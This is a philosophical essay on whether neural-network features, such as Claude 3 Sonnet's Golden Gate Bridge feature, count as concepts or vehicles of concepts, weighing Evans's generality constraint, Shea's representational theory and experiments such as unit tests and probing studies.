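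Evans called states like these informational states, and counted perception, memory and what people learn from others as sources of them. He took the notion as basic and refused to define it in terms of belief, partly because someone can be in such a state without believing what it represents. A visual illusion, for example, persists after the viewer knows that it is an illusion. The content of an informational state is nonconceptual, which means that someone can be in the state without having the concepts needed to describe what it represents. Maria can see a specific shade of blue, for example, without having a concept of that shade.

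He explained informational content using a photograph of a red ball on a yellow square. Its content, in his notation, is

Red(x) & Ball(x) & Yellow(y) & Square(y) & On Top Of(x, y)

On Evans's account, the content of a photograph of a red ball on a yellow square doesn't name any particular ball or square, so a photograph of a different red ball on a different yellow square could have exactly the same content. Yet each photograph is *of* the ball that was in front of the camera. Evans says that a photograph is of whichever ball we should compare it with to judge its accuracy. Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that this is incoherent, because if the content mentions no particular ball, there is no particular ball to compare it with. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, replies that Burge has misread the passage, because Evans was writing about the accuracy of the mechanism. This reply answers the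 charge, since to find out whether the camera worked, we have to look at the ball that was in front of it, even if the picture would fit another ball just as well.

Evans rejected what he called the photograph model of mental representation, on which a thought is about an object if that object caused it in the right way. He held that the thinker must also be able to tell the object apart from all others, for instance by locating it or recognising it. Evans admitted that we often talk as if the causal link were enough, and explained this by how we interpret one another. If a visitor says "I'd like to register a complaint", a receptionist may answer, "Then you want to see Mr X." The receptionist can say this because they know the visitor's aim and what would achieve it, even though the visitor has never heard of Mr X and may have expected a form to fill in. Burge cites these remarks on interpretation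 as evidence that Evans made perception depend too much on language. As Grush says, however, the remarks are about why other people ascribe such thoughts, and Evans does not require the thinker to interpret anything.

### When the person has the information

An animal can do a good deal with informational states alone. In one of Evans's examples, rats swim towards the source of a sound. Their hearing guides where they go, as well as letting them distinguish one sound from another. Evans held that a state acquires spatial content for an animal through such links between hearing and useful behaviour, but he thought evolution could produce these links long before it produced a conscious subject.

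Evans held that a person has the information only if the state also serves as input to a "thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system", so that what the person thinks, plans and decides varies with the information. Suppose Maria hears her phone ringing on her left, judges that it is in the kitchen, and decides to go there. If the sound had come from her right, she would have judged that the phone was in the hall and gone there instead. If the state had no such connection to her thinking, Evans would say that a part of her brain had the information but she did not.

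He illustrated the difference with blindsight. People who lose part of the primary visual cortex, the area where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, report that they see nothing in the corresponding part of their visual field. But if an experimenter shows them something there and makes them choose between answers, such as whether a line is vertical or horizontal, they are right much more often than chance. They say they are only guessing, and they tend not to act on the information unprompted. So visual information affects what they do, but it doesn't reach their deliberations the way the sound of the phone reaches Maria's.

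The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision, which patients don't acknowledge because they are cautious about claiming to see. He draws on signal detection theory, which shows how this could happen. Suppose that an internal signal varies randomly, with an average of 0 when the screen is blank, an average of 1 when it shows a faint shape, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Someone who says "I saw something" only when the signal exceeds 2.5 will say so on about 7 per cent of the trials with a shape. But if they have to choose which of two screens had the shape, and pick the one with the stronger signal, they will be right about 76 per cent of the time. If Phillips is right, Evans chose a poor example. Evans could still use an imaginary patient who is unaware of the shape, since the condition he proposes does not depend on whether such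 people exist.

The condition also implies that whether a person has a piece of information depends on how the inner state that registers it is connected to the rest of their thinking. Suppose that an injury cut the state that registers the direction of the ringing off from the rest of Maria's thinking, but left it connected to the muscles that turn her head. The state itself might be unchanged and still respond to the same sounds, but Maria would no longer have the information in Evans's sense. Nobody could discover this by studying the state in isolation, because only its relation to the rest of her thinking has changed.

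The same is true of the abilities that make up a concept. Some state in Maria's brain may be active whenever she thinks of someone as tall, and may help her to do so. But Maria, not the state, puts together the thought that Ben is tall, judges that it is true, and infers that Ben will have to duck under the kitchen door. The state only takes part in these activities. A more complicated state would also only take part, as long as it remained one of the things her thinking uses.

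### Objections to Evans

The *Varieties* passage on blindsight is also about consciousness, where it is most vulnerable. Evans held that an informational state becomes a conscious experience only when it serves as input to a system that applies concepts. Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, object that he reverses the explanation. They argue that patients with blindsight fail to reason with what their eyes pick up because they don't experience it, which gives no reason to think that a creature without concepts can't have experiences. They add that experimenters have induced blindsight in animals by removing part of the visual cortex. If these animals differ from animals without blindsight, it can't be right to treat all animals as if they had it.

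Bermúdez and Macpherson trace the problem to two strands in Evans's thinking. One is the neo-Kantian belief that persons are distinctive and that the realm of reasons must be kept apart from the realm of nature, which they think he inherited from P. F. Strawson. The other is naturalistic. Evans explained thinking about a place by the ability to find it, and thinking about an object one can see by the ability to keep track of it. Creatures that can't reason or speak have both abilities, so they seem a poor basis for a sharp division between persons and everything else. Bermúdez and Macpherson conclude that Evans's position is unstable, and would keep the naturalistic strand. In their view, perceptual information becomes experience when it can be used to start and control action, whether or not the creature has concepts.

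This is a strong objection to Evans's view of experience. But he could give up that view and keep his account of concepts, since a rat might consciously hear a sound without being able to think of it as a sound. Bermúdez and Macpherson would accept this, because they hold that only creatures with language have concepts. In their view, having a concept involves being able to give reasons for applying it. They do question whether information has to reach a reasoner for the whole creature to have it. On their view it would be natural to say that the rat, and not just part of its brain, has the information about where the sound is.

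The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) makes a related complaint, that Evans is unclear about whether nonconceptual content is personal or subpersonal. It adds that he seems to have regarded perceptual states as non-conscious until the person brings concepts to bear on them. Most later philosophers have used "nonconceptual content" for the content of conscious perception. The best reply on Evans's behalf is that nonconceptual content needn't belong to a single level. Depending on what it is connected to, a state with such content can belong only to a part of the brain, as in blindsight, or be information that the person has, as when Maria hears her phone.

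Others doubt that thinkers have to meet the generality constraint in full. Suppose Maria could think eight of the nine thoughts in the grid but could never think that Ben is hungry, and the reason wasn't something superficial like an injury. Under the strict constraint, either she can't really think about Ben, and so can't think that he is tall or that he is short, or she has no conception of being hungry, and so can't think that Sally is hungry or that Mary is. It seems more reasonable to credit her with all eight thoughts. Some philosophers therefore defend a weaker constraint, which requires only that a thinker can recombine a and F with a reasonable range of other concepts, and Heck mentions work by Jacob Beck that suggests unrestricted recombination is too strong a requirement. Evans could answer that he stated the constraint as an ideal. Either way, having a concept begins to look like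 a matter of degree, and neither version includes a rule for how many of these thoughts a thinker can lack and still have the concept.

Grzankowski accepts that thought is general but rejects Evans's further conclusion that thoughts and perceptions have different kinds of content. If separate abilities explain why Maria can recombine her thoughts, that conclusion is unnecessary and makes it harder to understand how she can believe exactly what she sees. Heck defends the difference by comparing perception to a mental map. Moving a landmark on a map changes its relations to many other landmarks at once, and a map has no parts that correspond to "not" or "or". A set of beliefs about the same places has that kind of structure, so Heck thinks it is misleading to give the map and the beliefs the same kind of content. Both Grzankowski and Heck explain the generality of thought by what the thinker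 is able to do.

In Evans's terms, a neural network feature such as Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is easier to regard as an informational state than as a concept. Adrian Cussins made a similar connection in 1990. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that networks of simple connected units were the natural subpersonal counterpart to nonconceptual experience. But before crediting the model with the concept of the bridge, Evans would have wanted to know whether it could think of the bridge as long, orange or closed for repairs, and whether it could reason from those thoughts. A high activation along one direction is not enough to show that it can do either.

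## The objection to treating features as concepts, premise by premise

Dennett's distinction and Evans's account of concepts together suggest an argument against studying features to find out which concepts a network has:

1. To have a concept is to have an ability that one exercises in thought.
2. Only a whole thinker has such abilities.
3. A feature is a part of a network.
4. So no feature has a concept.
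5. Feature-level analysis establishes only facts about features.
6. Facts about features cannot settle whether the whole network has a concept.
7. So anyone who studies features to find out which concepts a network has is answering the wrong question.

No author seems to have made this argument in full against language models. It is a reconstruction that combines Dennett's contrast between a thinker and its parts, Evans's view of concepts, and Hornsby and McDowell's idea that findings about parts do not bear on questions about persons.

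The closest published arguments have different targets. Boisseau (2024), in *The Metonymical Trap*, argues that cognitive predicates apply literally only to human agents. When people forget this, she argues, they mistake the machine used to do something for the person who does it. If she is right, Claude as a whole has no concepts either, whereas the reconstructed argument leaves that question open. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, warn that researchers have to impose abstractions on a model to make its workings understandable, and may then mistake those abstractions for the model's concepts. This warning concerns whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right label for a feature, but the reconstructed argument would apply even if every label were right.

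Someone who endorses the argument might mean any of three claims. The weakest, non-possession, is that features do not have concepts. A stronger claim, insufficiency, is that finding a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is not enough to show that the model has the concept of the bridge. The strongest, irrelevance, is that facts about features have no bearing on whether the model has the concept.

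Steps 1 to 4 support only non-possession, because they limit what a feature can have but not what someone could learn about a network by examining its features. Step 6 could state either insufficiency or irrelevance, depending on what "settle" means. If it means that facts about features cannot decide the question by themselves, step 6 states insufficiency. But step 7 requires irrelevance, since evidence can bear on the right question without deciding it. For example, a doctor who takes a patient's temperature to check for flu is addressing the right question, even though a high temperature doesn't settle it.

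### Abilities, thinkers and parts

Step 1 assumes one side of the dispute over whether concepts are abilities or mental representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), philosophers who identify concepts with abilities mostly do so because they doubt that mental representations explain anything. Michael Dummett, for example, pointed out that people can understand a second language by translating it into their first. He thought it useless to explain their understanding of the first language by translation into a mental language, because we would then have to explain how they understand the mental language. His opponents reply that a theory of abilities explains little about how thinking works, and that the best explanation of the abilities may involve mental representations.

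A critic of feature research doesn't have to win this dispute, because step 1 is about what it is to have a concept, not what a concept is. Many who think concepts are representations also tie them to thought. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, work in psychology and philosophy tends to count a representation as a concept only if it is of a type that can figure in cognition, and many theorists also require that it recombine freely with others. On that view too, Maria has the concept of a bridge only if she has a representation she can think with.

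It is harder to say how much someone must be able to do to have a concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a fairly low standard. The person must be reasonably good at deciding what the concept applies to and at the tasks that go with it. By this standard, a child has learned the concept of addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before, though she may have learned it only in part if she can't yet handle negative numbers. Nicholas Shea, replying to commentators in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, allows that many important aspects of how humans think with concepts may not be necessary for having them. A lower standard makes it easier for a network to have concepts, but it makes little difference for a feature, because a feature doesn't do sums.

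Taken literally, step 2 is false. All of Maria except her left little finger is a part of Maria, and if she lost the finger, that part would go on thinking about bridges. But this problem concerns very large parts, and a critic can avoid it by saying that only a thinker has the abilities in question, since a single direction in activation space is not plausibly a thinker.

A more important limit on step 2 is that it reserves only abilities, not content, for the whole thinker. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, gives the example of a child who can see how far away things are. A vision scientist explains this by attributing information about retinal disparity, the difference between the images in the two eyes, to the child's visual system. The child can't think about retinal disparity, and would fail Evans's generality constraint for that concept. But the constraint applies to descriptions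 of her thoughts, not to descriptions of her visual system. Yetman, in *Representation in Large Language Models*, defends attributing subpersonal representations of this kind to language models to explain particular things they do. Someone could accept every step of the objection and still agree with him.

Whether step 3 is true depends on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). Researchers can intervene on all of these inside the model. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes refers to what the internal component represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In that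 usage step 3 is false, because the bridge itself is not inside Claude.

Even in the internal sense, a direction is an odd sort of part. It can't be cut out like a kidney, because each neuron contributes to many directions at once. Williams and colleagues also question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into components, since autoencoders yield coarser or finer features depending on the experimenters' choices. This matters for deciding which features are real, but it doesn't affect step 3, because each feature is far less than the whole network however researchers divide it.

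### Having a concept and being one

Hardly anyone denies step 4. When Anthropic announced that it had found millions of concepts in Claude, it was saying that features *are* concepts. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes vectors as encoding concepts. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), the network might represent the sentence "dogs jump" by their sum, (2.6, 1.5). None of these descriptions implies that the vector for "dogs" can think about dogs.

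The title of a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", comes closer. They found that they could decode from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Read literally, the title credits a part of the model with knowledge. But as Williams and colleagues report, the paper describes its aim as extracting the model's own "internal belief", which attributes the belief to the model as a whole.

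Being a concept is different from having one, just as being money is different from having money. If Maria has a ten-pound note in her pocket, the note is money, but only Maria has money. Step 4 is therefore no objection to the claim that the bridge feature is a concept. Rejecting that claim requires an argument about what concepts are.

Peacocke objects to identifying concepts with mental representations. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he considers the proposal that if someone has a concept in virtue of a representation inside them, we may as well call that representation the concept. He calls this a legitimate notion of a kind of representation, but not quite the notion of a concept. He argues that there may be concepts no human will ever acquire, for instance because the sun destroys human life first, but that it makes no sense to say there are mental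 representations in nobody's mind. *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2007) compares the view that concepts are abstract objects with the view that they are mental representations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defenders of the second view can answer Peacocke by distinguishing a type of representation from its instances, as we distinguish the word "chair" from the many occasions on which people say it. An unacquired concept would then be a type with no instances.

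The reply seems adequate. But even if Peacocke is right, the bridge feature isn't a concept because concepts are abstract, not because the feature is only a part. He also doesn't object to the idea that a representation inside the thinker underlies possession of the concept, so his view gives little support to anyone who thinks such representations are irrelevant.

On the representational view, a representation is a concept only if it can figure in thinking. To show that the bridge feature is a concept, researchers would therefore need to show that the model can think with it. They would have to ask what the whole model can do even if they claimed only that the feature is a concept, not that the model has one.

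### What facts about parts can settle

Step 5 is true of a bare record of which texts activate a feature, but not of most of the experiments that matter, in which researchers change something inside the model and then see what the whole model does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should predict "are" and not "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Decoding from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. When another team erased the information about number, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Making verbs agree is something the model does, so the experiment established a fact about the model.

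A critic could repair step 5 by adding "and about their effects on the output". The rest of the argument would then depend on step 6, which does not follow from the earlier steps. A counterexample comes from Peter Hacker, a critic of psychological talk about parts. *The Metonymical Trap* borrows his example of a clock, which can indicate the time although its face cannot. The clock's wheels can't indicate the time either, but someone who examines them can learn a good deal about whether the clock will show the right time.

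Suppose a clock's minute hand drives its hour hand through two pairs of toothed wheels. In the first pair, a wheel with 10 teeth drives one with 30, which slows the motion by a factor of 3. In the second, a wheel with 8 teeth drives one with 32, which slows it by a further factor of 4. The hour hand then turns once for every 3 × 4 = 12 turns of the minute hand, as it should. If a repairer replaced the 32-tooth wheel with a 33-tooth one, the hour hand would turn once for every 3 × 33/8 = 12.375 turns of the minute hand, and after twelve hours it would be about 22 minutes behind. Anyone could work this out by counting teeth, without watching the clock run. Although no wheel tells the time, facts about the wheels and how they fit together determine that this clock will tell it wrongly.

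Hornsby would answer that persons are no more like clocks than they are like masses of gas. But even when a word applies only to whole persons and animals, facts about their parts can bear on whether it applies. "Sees" is on Wittgenstein's list of such words, and a surgeon who finds that both of a patient's optic nerves are severed knows that the patient can't see, although nerves themselves don't see.

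A critic would need to add the autonomy of personal explanation to get from step 4 to irrelevance, and even that may not be enough. Autonomy concerns what explains a person's thoughts and actions, but irrelevance concerns what counts as evidence about them. Footprints across a lawn can be evidence that Maria walked to the shed without explaining why she went. Hornsby says in her paper's abstract that her position does not interfere "with the projects of sub-personal psychology". On Drayson's account, McDowell goes further and takes subpersonal theories to be irrelevant to our metaphysical understanding of the mind. But that is a claim about what thinking is, so findings about a person's parts could still help show whether that person can think a particular thought.

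Dennett supplied a better reason to doubt that features can settle whether a model has a concept. It may make sense to say that a chess computer thinks it is good to get its queen out early, even though nothing in its program represents this. By analogy, a model might have a concept that no single feature represents. The example counts against expecting one part for each thought, but examining the program could still help, because someone who understood all of it could work out that the computer would tend to bring its queen out early.

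### From a feature to a concept

The opposite mistake is to infer that a model has the concept of X because researchers have found a feature for X in it. This would be a fallacy even if the feature passed every test for being a feature.

Suppose an email program uses a small trained network to attach a map of San Francisco to any message about the Golden Gate Bridge. One unit in the network becomes active when a message names the bridge in any of fifty languages or includes a photograph of it. Ablating this unit stops the maps, and holding it at a high value adds a map to every message. The unit responds to the bridge and influences the output, so it is a feature for the bridge. But the program can't judge that the bridge is orange, infer that it crosses water or wonder who built it, so in Evans's sense it has no concept of the bridge. Someone who accepts Freiesleben's lower bar might credit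 the program with a small part of the concept, since it recognises the bridge and performs one task, but that is much less than people usually mean when they say that Claude has the concept.

Beckmann and Queloz know that a feature must do more than correlate with the bridge, and they discuss further conditions. One is that the feature should help cause what the model does about the bridge, in a way that explains the model's success. Another is that it should be possible to apply the feature correctly or incorrectly. On one account, training makes this possible by giving an internal state the function of representing something, so that activating the state for anything else is an error. These are reasonable tests of whether a state represents the bridge, but the unit in the email program passes them too. It explains why the right messages get maps, and if training selected it for responding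 to the Golden Gate Bridge, then responding to the Brooklyn Bridge is an error. So passing these tests doesn't show that a whole system has the concept.

Beckmann and Queloz raise the question of correctness because the steered Claude called itself the Golden Gate Bridge. This is weak evidence that Claude has the concept, because the researchers produced the error by holding the feature far above its normal range. Mistakes the model made without interference, such as confusing the bridge with a similar one, would be more informative.

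The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, made a parallel point about belief. They argued that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it, so that it causes behaviour appropriate to its content. They later proposed four criteria that a state can meet to varying degrees. For the concept of the bridge, appropriate behaviour would have to include making different judgements about the bridge and drawing conclusions from them. Claude 3 Sonnet, unlike the email program, could at least answer varied questions about the bridge, which is a reason to credit the model with the concept. But this reason comes from what the model could do in conversation, not from the feature alone.

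Behavioural evidence has its own weaknesses. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk on testing whole systems, recommends drawing on methods developed for studying animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, and suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. Millière and Buckner warn that a model can also succeed for the wrong reasons, for instance because the test questions were in its training data. They recommend combining careful behavioural experiments with interventions on a model's internal states. If they are right, features can help answer the question that the objection says they miss, by helping to show whether a correct answer about the bridge came from more than memorised text.

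This leaves Beckmann and Queloz's claim that features are "functionally analogous" to human concepts because they unify many presentations of one thing. In their words, a model that forms features "replicates a core function of concepts". A feature can be like a concept in this respect even if it doesn't have any concepts. The analogy doesn't have to hold in every respect. An artificial heart replicates a core function of a natural heart by pumping blood, even if it releases none of the same hormones.

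The objection has more force where Beckmann and Queloz move from the feature to the model. They take the feature's specificity to suggest that Claude "had grasped the connections" between the bridge's many appearances. Grasping a connection is something a thinker does, and the unit in the email program brings the same appearances together even though the program grasps nothing. They are more careful later, when they conclude from the steering experiment that the model has acquired "a functional analogue" of conceptual understanding. But in their abstract they drop the qualification and write that conceptual understanding emerges when a model forms features.

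They also mean less by "conceptual understanding" than Evans meant by having a concept. It is the lowest of their three tiers, and a model reaches the next when it connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Evans held that nobody could have the concept of Michael Jordan before being able to think something of that kind about him. Freiesleben reports that Florian Boge uses a more modest term, "functional concept proxies", for representations that function as a concept in certain contexts without capturing its relations to other concepts. That description better fits the evidence about the bridge feature considered by itself.

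## Features as vehicles of concepts

Someone can grant that only a thinker has concepts and still hold that features are a good place to look for them. A thinker may have a concept by having an internal representation that plays a certain role in its thinking. If so, the model possesses the concept, and the feature is the representation that carries it.

This idea belongs to the representational theory of mind, whose best-known defender was Jerry Fodor. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) describes it as the theory that thinking is a causal process in which physical items with meanings interact. Suppose Maria thinks that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange and infers that it isn't grey. According to the theory, a state of her brain that includes a symbol for the bridge causes another state that includes the same symbol. Shea writes that "[t]hinking is something we do with concepts,"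 and on this view Maria thinks about the bridge because she has the symbol and can use it.

The bridge feature could be such a symbol only if it represents the bridge in the first place.

### What makes an internal state represent something

Yetman proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something, such as the bridge. The state must carry information about the bridge, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour concerning the bridge, meaning behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

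The condition about information is easy to meet. Yetman measures the information that a state R carries about a thing z as

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R)

Here H(z) is the uncertainty about whether the bridge has come up, and H(z|R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the feature's state. Suppose half the texts in a set are about the bridge, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the feature is active on 90 per cent of the texts about the bridge and 10 per cent of the others, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the feature carries about 0.53 bits of information. Any amount above zero meets the condition, so even a feature that responded equally to all bridges would meet it.

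The other conditions exclude more. A map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but a driver navigating by it doesn't use that information, so for the driver the map represents the streets and not the ink.

Yetman thinks the bridge feature appears to meet all four conditions, and cites the steering experiment. Steering is good evidence that the feature has a causal role, but weaker evidence that it enables the model's ordinary competence with the bridge, because the steered model brought up the bridge where it was irrelevant. A more direct test would be to remove the feature while the model answers questions about the bridge. If the feature enables that competence, the model should do worse on those questions, but about as well as before on questions about the Brooklyn Bridge. If it did as well as before on both, this wouldn't prove that the feature had no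 role. Yetman points out that a network may have two mechanisms that are each enough to produce the same behaviour.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) divides exploitation into two questions. The first is whether later processing is causally sensitive to the internal state. In an example he borrows from Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and the pattern of their hues happens to match something in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so the hues represent nothing. The second question is whether the system succeeds at its tasks because its internal states match the world. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

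Steering shows that later layers are causally sensitive to the bridge feature. The question about success is harder because it depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails to name the capital but correctly predicts what people write. The first phase of training rewards only the prediction of text, which suggests that the model's states represent patterns in what people write. Commercial models such as Claude also go through a second phase, in which people or other models rate their answers (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026). These ratings can depend on whether an answer is true. But the bridge feature may have formed in the first phase and not changed in the second, in which case it is less clear that it represents the bridge itself.

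Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training can make error possible by giving internal states a function. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they hold that a state represents something only if it stands in suitable causal and informational relations to the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Training counts as selection because it preserves the states that help the model do well. The account doesn't require cameras or limbs, since text can provide the link to the world. Williams sees a difficulty with such indirect links because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, which makes a word a poor sign that the thing is present.

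The bridge feature activates weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. These activations look like small errors if training gave the feature the function of indicating the Golden Gate Bridge. But they might also help the model predict text, because a text about the Brooklyn Bridge, for example, is more likely than most to mention the Golden Gate Bridge a few lines later. In that case, training would have selected the weak activations too, and they wouldn't be errors. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would have to find out what the weak activations contribute to the model's predictions, not just which texts activate the feature.

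Yetman leaves the possibility of error out of the conditions, arguing that an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one to failure. A driver who stays on the highways does just as well with a map that is accurate only about the highways as with a fully accurate one. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. These examples show that misrepresentation doesn't explain every failure, but they don't show that a state could represent the bridge even if nothing would count as misrepresenting it.

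A state could meet all of these conditions without being a concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand anything or have mental properties. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation, but they find the evidence for beliefs and desires in these models inconclusive.

### From representation to concept

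English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds. Shea points out that this kind of hearing relies on representations that sort sounds into categories, but that people don't need to be able to think with those representations. He reserves "concept" for representations that people freely recombine when they deliberate.

Shea begins his book by asking readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. They have presumably never seen one, but they can use the images and assumptions supplied by their concepts of crabs and of skiing to work out what the crab does with its claws. On Shea's account, a concept is a label in working memory. It can combine with any other such label, whatever the two stand for, and so satisfies something like Evans's generality constraint. It also gives access to information in special-purpose systems, such as a mental map of a town or a sense of how a movement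 would feel. Shea therefore calls concepts an interface between general reasoning and these systems.

*Distinctively Human*, Fisher's commentary on the book, illustrates this with lavender. Someone who thinks that lavender is a purple plant can infer that some plants are purple. They can use the same concept to picture lavender by their front door, imagine the sound of the bees, and decide to plant some.

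Shea's earlier paper *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* draws a related distinction. The step from "this is the Golden Gate Bridge" to "this is in San Francisco" depends on what the thought is about, and would be a mistake if the thought were about the Brooklyn Bridge. The step from "the bridge is long and orange" to "the bridge is orange" would be correct for any object and any two properties. A basic neural network has many dispositions to take content-specific steps like the first. Human reasoning combines such steps with ones that work for any content.

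Most of the evidence about the bridge feature concerns dispositions like the step to San Francisco. When the feature is very active, the later layers make text about the bridge more likely. To show that the feature is a label in Shea's sense, researchers would need to find that the model uses it when denying or supposing something about the bridge, or when drawing a conclusion by logic alone. The steered model's statement that it was the bridge is evidence of recombination, because few people are likely to have written such a sentence before. It is weak evidence, though, because the researchers were amplifying the feature so strongly.

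Fisher concludes that language models lack concepts because, without senses or limbs, they can't simulate seeing, smelling or picking lavender. She adds that they process only linguistic form, but this was already untrue of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose bridge feature responded to photographs. However, recognising a bridge in a photograph falls short of imagining a walk across it.

In his reply in The Brains Blog's symposium, Shea is less definite. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can have more or less demanding definitions. One definition could require everything he finds in human conceptual thinking, including working memory, control of attention and monitoring of one's own thoughts. Another could require only the capacity for general-purpose combination, in which case young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would have concepts. He adds that a model that has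 learned how colours resemble one another may already have a special-purpose system in which it could run simulations. In the book he also observed that most deep neural networks did not yet plan, but language models now plan and carry out long tasks, so that difference from humans has narrowed. On the less demanding definition, whether the model has a concept of the bridge depends on whether it can combine its representation of the bridge with its other representations, which researchers can test.

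Machery (2026), in a review also called *Concepts at the Interface*, asks what links a label to its own body of information. Thinking about cats can make him think about poetry, but his concept of a cat doesn't seem to include access to his knowledge of poetry. Shea needs a way to exclude that knowledge, because he counts labels on different occasions as the same concept if they connect to the same stored information. Features raise the same problem, since the bridge feature may affect what the model writes about San Francisco, engineering and the colour orange, and it isn't obvious where these effects stop drawing on information about the bridge.

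### The 2022 unit tests

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned part of Fodor's theory of concepts into four experimental tests for neural networks. They modelled these on the unit tests used in software engineering, each of which checks one required behaviour of a program. Fodor had set five conditions on concepts: they are mental items that act as causes and effects, they apply to things in the world, they are constituents of thoughts, people learn many of them, and different people can share them.

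Lovering and Pavlick tested five image models, three of them pretrained on large image collections. The test images showed simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, consisted of ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout. The researchers trained one simple classifier to name the class from a model's internal vector, and others, called probes, to detect a single property such as the layout.

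The models broadly passed three of the tests. When images differed in only one of the relevant properties, the classifiers still named about 98 per cent of them correctly. Probes trained on each property in only one class still recognised it about 75 per cent of the time in new combinations, and did better after more varied training. When the experimenters removed information about layout from a vector, the probes for shape and outline mostly still worked.

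Every model failed the fourth test, which asked whether the representations of single properties caused the model's answers. If a classifier recognises a dax by its layout, shape and outline, then removing the information about layout should leave it guessing the layout, and right only a third of the time, but it did far better. So a probe could read the layout from one part of the vector, while the classifier seems to have relied on another. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the models may have had a separate representation for each whole class as well as representations of its constituents. They also allow that their method of removal, which took out a single direction, may be at fault. When they removed more directions, performance got worse for all the properties, including those they had meant to leave alone.

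For a theory that treats concepts as causes, this failure matters more than the three passes. Later experiments on language models have found the missing kind of causal evidence. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a language model, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Nanda and colleagues then added a vector that changed a square from "yours" to "mine". Yetman reports that the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

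Williams describes another experiment, which Pavlick published in 2024 with Merullo and Eickhoff. They found that a language model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The vector is roughly what a constituent of thought should be, because it is one internal item that works with many others. But people can do much more with the concept of a capital city than complete a pattern of countries and capitals.

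### Objections to the vehicle view

If features are only vehicles, facts about them may reveal little about what they represent. For example, two features may point in similar directions without the model treating what they represent as similar.

Sometimes, however, relations between vehicles do carry content. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires most when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the names of similar colours produced somewhat similar activations in language models. Williams, who discusses both cases, warns that the match with colours may be a side effect of how people use colour words. To show that similarity between activations represents similarity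 between colours, researchers would need evidence that later layers use it and that the model succeeds because of the match.

Philosophers who take concepts to be abilities, as Evans did, will reject the vehicle view's starting point. The two sides would often agree about who has a concept, because Shea also expects concepts to recombine freely. They would disagree about a model that passed every test of recombination even though it had no recurring internal state that stood for the bridge. Fodor would have to say the model lacked the concept, because nothing inside it could be the concept, while Evans could say the model had it, provided general abilities explained its performance. Evans's verdict seems more natural, since the model could do everything we would expect of someone with the concept. This suggests the vehicle view works better as an account of how some thinkers come to have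 concepts than as a definition of having one.

The network also might not use the directions that researchers pick out. The fourth unit test gives one reason for doubt, and Levinstein and Herrmann's probes give another. The probes could tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, but Yetman reports that their accuracy plummeted on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. They had probably found something that only correlated with truth in the original examples. Directions from an autoencoder raise a similar doubt, because the autoencoder's training selects them for reconstructing activations efficiently. If functions come from the model's own training, an autoencoder direction has a function only if it matches something that the model's training selected.

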